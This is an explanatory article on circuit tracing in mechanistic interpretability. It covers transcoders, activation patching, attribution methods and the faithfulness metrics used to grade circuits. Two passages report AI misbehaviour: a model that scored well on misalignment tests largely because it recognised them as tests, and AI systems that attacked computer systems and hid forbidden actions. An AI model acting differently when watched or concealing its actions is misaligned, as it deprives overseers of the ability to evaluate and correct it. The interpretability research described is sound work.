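# How Faithful Circuit Tracing Is to a Neural Network's Own Computation

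## What circuit tracing is and what would make its account faithful

Circuit tracing is a group of methods for explaining how a neural network arrives at a particular output. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as how a language model completes one sentence, and looks for a small set of internal units, and the influences between them, that account for it. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a network's internal computation in terms people can follow. In the best-known recent version, researchers first train a simpler substitute for part of the network and then trace the circuit through the substitute. The substitute can predict the right output through steps the network never takes, so a correct prediction does not show that the traced steps are the network's own.

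### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and a fixed formula converts them into probabilities.

Between input and output, each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the network learned for that token, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. If x is the stream at one position as it enters a layer, then, apart from some rescaling, a typical layer performs two additions:

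x′ = x + output of the attention heads

x″ = x′ + output of the MLP

Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, called the attention pattern. It uses these weights to sum vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. The pattern determines which positions the information comes from, and separate matrices determine what information the head carries.

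The MLP (multilayer perceptron) uses neurons to process each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. One common choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales the neuron's own output vector, and the MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into logits.

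Because every component adds to the same stream, a researcher can write a later component's input as a sum of contributions from earlier ones. The nonlinear functions make it harder to divide credit for the output in the same way. Two contributions may each be too weak to activate a neuron alone but activate it together, in which case there is no single obvious way to divide the credit between them.

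### From neurons to features and circuits

Early work on image models used neurons as the units of such an account, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He reports worse results for language models. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's rubric, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

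The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network must represent more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) write in *Circuit Tracing* that the network therefore has to "smear" each concept across many neurons. The extra concepts can fit because a space of a thousand dimensions, which has only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, has vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Interference between concepts stays small if few are present at once. A single neuron then helps represent many concepts, and the meaningful unit is a direction in the space of activations. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Cammarata, who once accepted it, now argues that the field misread the main evidence for it.

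Researchers who did accept it look for the directions by training a second model, which re-expresses the network's activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for the activations at one layer. A transcoder uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name.

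A circuit is a subset of a network's units, with the influences between them, offered as the explanation of a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic gave a small language model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Their circuit has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. On each path, features for the word strengthen features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym, and these strengthen the output "DAG". The circuit is a claim about the model's intermediate steps, and it could be false even though the model outputs "DAG".

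The units of a circuit have changed several times. In 2020 Chris Olah, Cammarata and others described circuits of neurons in an image model, and over the next few years researchers traced circuits of attention heads in small language models. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues built sparse feature circuits, which use SAE features as the units, and other groups introduced transcoders, which make the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues combined these ideas in the attribution graph, which maps the influences among tokens, features and outputs on a single prompt. They applied it to an 18-layer model and, in a companion paper, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

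### Mechanistic faithfulness

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if its intermediate steps match those the network performs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) introduces the problem with sorting algorithms, which can reach the same result by different steps. Given the list 2, 3, 1, selection sort swaps the smallest number into first place, giving 1, 3, 2, and then swaps the last two. Insertion sort moves the 1 left one place at a time, giving 2, 1, 3 and then 1, 2, 3. Both take two swaps and produce the same sorted list. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could describe one procedure while the machine ran the other, and so mispredict what would happen if the list were changed partway through.

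Ameisen and colleagues measure faithfulness by perturbing the network and its substitute in the same way and comparing the responses. The closer the match, the more faithful the substitute. Strictly, this measures a consequence of having the same mechanism, not the mechanism itself. That consequence matters because people want a circuit in order to predict what the network will do under untested conditions, and an unfaithful circuit can make those predictions wrong.

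Matching the network's outputs is the weakest standard of faithfulness, and it can be met automatically. When Ameisen and colleagues study a single prompt, they add the substitute's errors back in as fixed corrections. The corrected version then reproduces the network's output exactly, whatever its features are like. They point out that this match does not guarantee a shared mechanism, and compare the corrected version to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

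Accurate reconstruction of the intermediate activations is better evidence. A transcoder has to predict what an MLP adds to the residual stream, so its computation is checked at that layer. Olah grants that this considerably limits how far it can diverge from the model's, since two sorting programs that must hold the same list in memory after every step are probably the same program. But this check treats a layer as one step, so the transcoder could still use a different mechanism within the layer.

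Olah's toy model is a network that computes absolute values. For each number x it uses two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered almost exactly those two units per number. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder acquired an extra feature that responded to that point as a whole and produced the whole answer for it. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem because the answer is correct, but the network has no separate mechanism for that point. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. Still, one constructed case is enough to prove that a transcoder can have low error and the wrong mechanism. The toy model doesn't show how often this happens in transcoders for real language models.

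How plausible an explanation seems to people is a poorer guide to its faithfulness than either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that several interpretability methods, including SAEs and even causal analyses, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analyses of the day, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions depicted, because they had not corrected for the number of statistical comparisons. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible, since a network's real mechanism need not make sense to a person.

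The word "faithfulness" also names a number. In work that tests circuits by ablation, which means switching parts of the network off, the faithfulness score is the share of the behaviour that survives when the researcher switches off everything outside the circuit. A high score is evidence that the circuit contains enough of the network to produce the behaviour under that treatment. It leaves open what the surviving parts compute, and a researcher can pick out exactly the right attention heads and still tell the wrong story about them. (Whether the reasoning a model writes out before its answer reflects how it reached that answer is a different question again, though researchers discuss it under the same name.)

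### Representation and computation

Olah traces the whole difficulty to the field's move from modeling representation with SAEs to modeling computation with transcoders, a change he thinks researchers, himself included, made without noticing how large it was. An SAE's features are directions that describe the activations at one place in the network. If they are individually intelligible and add up to the activations, they are a valid account of those activations. They may be an awkward basis for understanding what the network does next, but in Olah's view they will not mislead anyone about it, because describing activations involves no claim about it. A transcoder's features stand between an input and an output, and a researcher who uses them in a circuit is claiming that the network produces the output through them. That claim can be false even when every feature is intelligible and the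 error is low.

An SAE trained on a network with random weights may describe its activations correctly, since even random weights preserve much of the structure of the text. But a researcher would be mistaken to treat the SAE's features as evidence of something the network had learned. Modelling representation is safe only in the narrow sense that it can't misdescribe the steps of the network's computation, because it makes no claim about them.

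Olah also separates faithfulness from simplicity. Suppose a network represents a continuous quantity, such as an angle, and a transcoder approximates it with many separate features, each covering a small range. The account might be true to the mechanism but much longer than necessary. He thinks this extra complexity makes the network harder to understand, whereas a failure of faithfulness "cuts at the heart" of the field's hope for explanations people can trust. He adds that many complaints about SAEs and transcoders involve both problems, and that faithfulness is probably a matter of degree.

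### Where practice stands

Two prominent teams have since turned away from the goal that motivated these methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change on 1 December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to doing whatever seems most likely to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It cites new opportunities from more capable models and the field's record, in which very incomplete understanding produced useful results while near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach".

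The team bases much of its argument on its own work on SAEs, which occupied it for much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but came to think they could not interpret this number, because perfect reconstruction was unrealistic and nobody knew what a given amount of error implied. They learned more from objective tests that stand in for a real goal, which they call proxy tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said the general pattern was that SAEs do well at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler tools do better when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

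The team's favourite example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, largely because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a single vector associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Nanda said in the talk that ambitious reverse-engineering had been basically useless here. The written statement is milder. It does not rule out reaching the larger goal with time and investment, says such work should not stop, and recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders. The objection is mainly that the methods take too much effort and investment for how useful they are, not that the circuits are false.

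Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the old agenda as fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the preceding year, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, the team had moved towards research likely to affect safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's other reasons concern the models more than the method. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch less than it used to. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators then need to know what drove the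 behaviour.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method from the newer direction. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, with no explicit reward for faithfulness. In Olah's terms, this models representation, because the text describes what an activation contains but not the steps by which the network computed it. Only a circuit is meant to show those steps.

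## Circuits found by switching parts off, and the scores that grade them

Older methods of finding circuits work on the network itself, without training a substitute for any part of it. They switch off one part at a time and keep the parts whose loss changes the output. The resulting circuit therefore can't inherit errors from an imperfect substitute. The weakness of these methods is that a network with most of its parts switched off may not work the way it did when whole.

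### Activation patching

The basic experiment uses a pair of prompts and a metric to score the importance of each part of the network. The task researchers have studied most is indirect object identification (IOI). A clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the network should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, a third name, such as "Sally", replaces the second "John", so the network has little reason to prefer either of the earlier names. The metric m is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that m averages 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones for GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019.

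The researcher runs the network on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations. She then runs it on the clean prompt, but overwrites the output of one component, a, with the stored value:

effect of a = m(clean prompt, a set to its corrupted value) − m(clean prompt)

A large drop means the component was carrying information about which name appeared twice. Kevin Wang and colleagues used a version of this procedure to work out by hand an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small. It became the most studied circuit in any language model.

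Overwriting a component's output changes what every later component receives. Patching an edge, the connection from one component to a later one, sends the corrupted value only to that later component. Edges give a more specific circuit, but a model has many more edges than components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting attention heads and MLPs as the components.

### Automated discovery and the gradient shortcut

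In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, for automatic circuit discovery. It takes a set of prompt pairs, a metric and a threshold. It patches each edge in turn, working from the output back towards the input. If the network's output changes by less than the threshold, the edge stays patched; otherwise the algorithm restores it. The restored edges form the circuit, and a higher threshold gives a smaller one. Because ACDC tests each edge with the previously rejected edges still patched, it can detect some combined effects that patching edges separately would miss. It requires at least one run of the network per edge, and larger models have more edges and need more computation per run.

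Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and L is the metric with its sign reversed. The gradient ∇ᵥL is the rate at which L changes with v's input, measured on the clean prompt. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then builds a circuit from the edges with the largest absolute scores.

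The shortcut ignores how the function behaves away from the clean prompt. Suppose L is the activation of a single ReLU neuron. The neuron's input is −1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted prompt, so its activation is 0 on the first and 3 on the second. Patching would change L by 3, but EAP multiplies the change in input, 4, by the slope at −1, which is zero, and gives the edge a score of 0.

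Hanna and colleagues reduce this error with integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. In their variant, EAP-IG, the network runs on blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, e and e′:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/K) Σₖ ∇ᵥL, measured at e′ + (k/K)(e − e′), for k = 1 to K

With K = 5 in the invented case, the neuron's input takes the values 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, −0.2 and −1. The slope is 1 at three of these points and 0 at the other two, so the average is 0.6 and the score is 2.4, much closer to 3. Five steps were also enough in practice, using up to five times as much compute as EAP.

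Hanna and colleagues compared circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small by the share of the network's performance that each recovered. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on every task, and sometimes far better. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, without which little else works. On IOI, approximating the patching scores still made the circuits worse. Circuits built from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off around 0.6. EAP-IG was better than EAP at ranking the few dozen most important edges, but its scores were not consistently closer to the true effects in size.

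Earlier work had judged automated methods by how many components their circuits shared with circuits people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues found this overlap a poor guide to how well a circuit performs. A circuit may share most of its components with another and still lack an edge essential to the task. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a thing's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 0.61 of performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 0.20 on the category task.

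### The faithfulness score and current standings

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compute the faithfulness score in the form that has since become common, where m(circuit) is the metric with everything outside the circuit ablated:

faithfulness score = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(model) − m(all ablated))

Circuit completeness uses the same formula as faithfulness but applies it to the circuit's complement, which is everything outside the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

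Suppose, to invent an example, that a network scores 4.0 on some task and 0.5 with everything ablated. The circuit alone scores 3.3, and the network without the circuit scores 1.2. Then

faithfulness score = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80

circuit completeness = (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.20

The two scores needn't add up to 1. If the complement had also scored 3.3, both would be 0.80, and the circuit would be sufficient for most of the behaviour but hardly necessary for it. The faithfulness score can also exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out parts that pushed the model away from the right answer.

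Whether a score above 1 is good depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore grade discovery methods in two ways. They have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and plot the faithfulness score f against the share of edges k. Then they compute

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

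The circuit performance ratio (CPR) favours methods that find the parts that help performance. The circuit–model distance (CMD), where 0 is the best score, favours methods that reproduce the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. A circuit with f = 1.3 raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.3 in CMD. CMD is the relevant score for learning what the network does.

The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on language models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It gives each example a fixed set of corrupted counterparts and scores methods on a private test set. In the first results, the best methods were attribution methods, the family that includes EAP, and methods that use gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition later that year in which entrants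 improved results by combining several methods and by discarding components whose contributions were unstable. In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that the best attribution method on the benchmark was RelP, which takes gradients through a version of the network with its nonlinearities frozen. EAP and ACDC are now used mainly for comparison. But the benchmark ranks methods by the faithfulness score, so improving on it means recovering the network's outputs with fewer edges.

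### The same circuit under different ablations

In the invented example, suppose the researcher first ablates each excluded part by setting it to its average over many prompts, then switches to setting it to its value on one corrupted prompt. Suppose the circuit alone now scores 2.25 rather than 3.3 and, for simplicity, the other values stay the same. The faithfulness score falls to (2.25 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.50, though neither the network nor the circuit has changed.

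A published circuit's score can depend on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. It also retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported to recover 87% of the logit difference. Wang's team had described a circuit of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the test closest to the original hypothesis, the median recovery was well over 100%. Scores fell when they replaced the ablated activations with values from corrupted prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position.

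Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Wang's team averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher figures. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations.

Some of this sensitivity makes sense, because different ways of switching off a component can test different tasks, and different circuits can be right for them. Setting a component to zero deletes everything it carries. Setting it to an average, or to its value on a similar prompt, deletes only what varies between the prompts. All IOI prompts call for a name next, so a circuit tested with zeros needs the parts that work this out, but a circuit tested with averages doesn't.

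Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny network compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of x's seen so far. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Zeroing the edge breaks the network, but replacing its value with the one from another prompt has no effect. Three discovery algorithms, including ACDC, had seemed to make mistakes on this network and a similar one because they substituted values from other prompts while the answer key assumed zeros. When the key was changed to assume the same substitution, all three scored perfectly.

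An ablation can also insert information. In a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, averaging every component leaves the network right about a third of the time, which is chance. Swapping in activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport takes accuracy to 0%, because those activations favour a wrong answer, and the circuit also scores 0% under this treatment. (Its discoverers had wanted to locate where recall happens, not to find everything the task needs, so this doesn't refute them.)

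A faithfulness score can therefore be interpreted only with reference to the ablation used to compute it, and scores from papers that ablated differently are not comparable. MIB uses fixed prompt pairs, which makes its rankings comparable with each other, but only for that kind of ablation.

### Why recovering the output is not enough

Even when everyone agrees on the ablation, a circuit that scores close to 1 can be wrong about the mechanism. The simplest reason is that the score is an average over prompts. For example, hypothetical recoveries of 160%, 150%, 30% and 8% average 87%, although the circuit matches the network on none of the four prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched the network well on average but missed on many individual prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. It also did consistently better when the repeated name came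 first in the sentence than when it came second. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, since a good circuit's score should vary little across prompts.

Ablation can also put the network into states it never reaches in normal use. The problem is worst when components' values are replaced with zeros or random noise, which can make the network's output erratic. Mueller and colleagues instead use values from real alternative prompts, so that each component takes a value it would have on some input. Even then, the circuit runs on one prompt while the rest of the network runs on another, possibly a combination that no single prompt produces. A circuit can therefore fail because the mixture disrupts it, or succeed by a route that the intact network doesn't use.

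Ablation can also understate a part's importance because other parts compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in the IOI circuit that do little while the heads that normally copy the name are working, but take over when those heads are ablated. If a head contributes 3.0 to the logit difference and a backup contributes 2.5 once that head is ablated, the metric falls by only 0.5. The head then looks unimportant, even though it supplied nearly all of the logit difference in the intact network. Researchers also call this the hydra effect. A circuit found by ablation may therefore leave out the part the network uses, and a behaviour that survives the loss of a circuit may rely on parts that were idle before.

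Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, measure a circuit's contribution without ablation, so the network has no damage to compensate for. They replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention patterns fixed, which lets them write an output as an exact sum of contributions and read the circuit's share from the sum. However, the circuit they find belongs to this substitute model, which may be unfaithful to the original network.

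### Stricter tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) examined how close published circuits come to an ideal. An ideal circuit would preserve the behaviour, contain everything that produces it and include nothing superfluous. They turned each requirement into a statistical test.

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full network should be about equally likely to score higher than the other. The test allows the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
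- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full network's scores. Any relation between them means that information relevant to the task survives outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits that researchers had deliberately compiled into small networks passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained networks did worse. Two of these came from toy transformers. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" comes "ley"), passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, the IOI circuit and one for naming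 a year later than a given year, came from GPT-2 small and passed none of the tests.

No discovered circuit passed the equivalence test. That test counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each prompt, so a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass it. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data gave no good reason to reject the hypothesis that the circuit meets the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests would miss a real defect.

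The IOI and later-year circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network. But they were larger than necessary, since about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half in the later-year circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Removing either circuit did more damage than removing the whole network when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to establish its quality, which agrees with what Miller and colleagues found about ablation.

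All these tests concern which parts belong in the circuit. Causal scrubbing also tests claims about what each part does. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced it in 2022. Suppose a researcher believes that a certain node detects whether a number is even. Then replacing its activation on 14 with its activation on 38 shouldn't change the output. Causal scrubbing makes every swap the hypothesis permits, inside and outside the circuit, and checks whether the output stays the same. It can therefore detect when a researcher has found the right heads but misunderstood what they do, which a faithfulness score can't.

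The method can catch a claim that ignores something important, but it is less able to catch one that is too detailed. If only evenness matters but the researcher claims that the node tracks the exact number, she will swap only between prompts with the same number, and the swaps will preserve the output. The full method also treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left path-level tests out of their study because they are often intractable. The simplified versions that spread through the field don't require researchers to explain each node. They test only whether a path matters, which the faithfulness score also addresses, so most published scores cover only the list of parts.

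### Sparse feature circuits

An attention head or a whole MLP is a coarse unit, and knowing that it matters leaves open what it contributes. Marks and colleagues looked for circuits made of SAE features instead. They worked with Pythia-70M, a small open model, and trained SAEs on its attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer. Each SAE splits an activation x into a sum of features and a remainder:

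x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The vectors v are the feature directions, the numbers f are the features' activations, b is a constant, and ε is the remainder that the SAE did not reconstruct. Because ε is added back, the network's behaviour is unchanged, and both features and remainders can serve as nodes. Marks and colleagues then estimated each node's effect using integrated gradients with ten steps, and kept the nodes and edges with effects above a threshold.

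The test case was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb has to agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". Feature circuits recovered most of the performance with fewer than 100 nodes on average, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to recover half. Arora and colleagues have since found neuron circuits of comparable size by taking neurons at a different point in the MLP. The feature circuits also did well on completeness, because ablating only a few of their nodes was enough to destroy the behaviour.

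But some of those nodes are remainders, the parts of the activations that the SAEs don't explain, and no one has interpreted them. The SAEs left between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, but when Marks and colleagues removed the remainders for the residual stream, the model's performance suffered severely, and no number of features could fully restore it. Removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. A faithfulness score that includes the remainders is therefore partly based on uninterpreted computation, and the share of unexplained variance is a poor measure of how much. Attribution graphs have error nodes of the same kind.

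The circuit that Marks and colleagues describe in most detail, for sentences like the one about the athlete, has 86 nodes and a faithfulness score of 0.21. They chose a high threshold to keep the circuit small enough to label by hand. The resulting explanation is easy to follow. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the intervening clause, and attention moves the information about number to the end of that clause, where it helps promote the correct verb form. This may correctly describe part of the mechanism, but by the faithfulness score, the circuit accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. Larger circuits for the same task score higher, but they have too many nodes to read easily.

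Marks and colleagues also tested whether a circuit could be useful. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender. A person examined the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for the group the classifier did worst on, such as male nurses, rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and further training raised it to 89.0%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that ablating 55 random features left it at 24.4%. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the researchers used their interpretations of the features to predict the effect of an edit, and the prediction was correct. The result supports their choice of features and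 the meanings they assigned. The edit didn't use the circuit's edges, so the order of the steps remains untested.

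## Training a sparse substitute for the network's MLP layers

The SAE features in Marks and colleagues' circuits describe the activations before and after each MLP, so an edge from a feature before the MLP to one after it has to pass through the MLP's entire computation. A transcoder avoids this by approximating the MLP in a form that is easier to trace.

### Getting past the neurons

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of what tracing through an MLP leaves unresolved. An SAE feature for Polish surnames sits before an MLP, and another feature sits after it. Patching on one prompt may show that the surname feature helps activate the later feature, but it doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

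The strength of the connection changes with the input. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(s + t − 1), where s is the strength of the surname feature and t that of another feature. If s = 0.5 and t = 0, the neuron is off, and a small change in s has no effect. If t = 1 instead, the neuron is on and passes on the whole change. The connection therefore has strength 0 on one prompt and 1 on another. The layer's Jacobian is the matrix of all such strengths, from every input of the layer to every output. In a real MLP, it combines the effects of thousands of neurons and differs from prompt to prompt. A researcher can average it over many prompts, but the average may not match the Jacobian on any of them.

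A transcoder is itself a small network with one hidden layer. Each of its features has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation aᵢ. In Dunefsky and colleagues' version,

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

transcoder(x) = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + b

where the b terms are constants. This is the form of a simple MLP, but with many more hidden units. Training minimises the squared difference from the real MLP's output plus a penalty on the activations, so that only a few features are active at once.

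If every MLP has a transcoder in its place, no neurons remain between one feature and the next. Feature i adds aᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and feature j in a later layer reads the stream through eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j's input at the same token position is

aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation aᵢ depends on the prompt, but the product dᵢ · eⱼ, called the virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. The nonlinearity is now inside the features, where it determines whether each one is active. Contributions between positions are also linear if the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), on Google DeepMind's open transcoders, gives this linearity as a main reason to use transcoders for circuits.

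Because these connections are fixed, a researcher can study a feature without running any prompts. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones. Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, raters found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

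### The cross-layer version

Ameisen and colleagues train a single substitute for all the MLPs together. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let xₗ be the residual stream at layer l, yₗ the output of the original MLP there, and Eₗ the matrix of encoder vectors. The activations of the layer's features are

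aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output is the sum of what features at this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷₗ = Σₖ D(k→l) aₖ, for k = 1 to l

D(k→l) is the matrix of decoder vectors from layer k to layer l. In a ten-layer network, a feature at layer 3 has eight decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 10. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

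error loss = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₗᵢ‖ · aₗᵢ)

Here dₗᵢ is the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end, and ‖dₗᵢ‖ is its length. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and c sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

Without the decoder length in the penalty, training could make every activation tiny and every decoder vector correspondingly long, which would leave the output unchanged and the penalty close to zero. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. At c · ‖d‖ · a = 3 it is 0.995, so doubling the activation adds less than 0.005. Each clearly active feature therefore adds about λ to the loss however strong it is, and the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Dunefsky and colleagues' L1 penalty grows in proportion to the activations, so two features at half strength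 add the same penalty as one at full strength.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) is the special case in which D(k→l) is zero unless k = l, so each feature has a single decoder vector. PLTs are much smaller because they need only L decoder matrices for L layers, while a CLT needs L(L + 1)/2. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) describes an open-source CLT for the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features per layer. Its 136 decoder matrices would hold about 18 billion parameters, while the model itself has little more than a billion. A CLT's extra decoders also let a feature write directly to a late layer, which shortens circuits but can skip steps that the network takes.

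### How well the substitute fits

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on their 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token position (L0). Its reconstruction error, normalised by the scale of the MLP outputs, was about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. In both models, larger CLTs had a better trade-off between error and sparsity. The open CLTs that Draye and colleagues trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

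These errors are measured one step at a time, with the original network's activations as the CLT's input at every layer. A harder test is to run the replacement model, which is the network with all its MLP outputs replaced by the CLT's estimates. Each layer then receives the imperfect results of earlier layers, so errors can compound, and the CLT gets inputs unlike those it was trained on.

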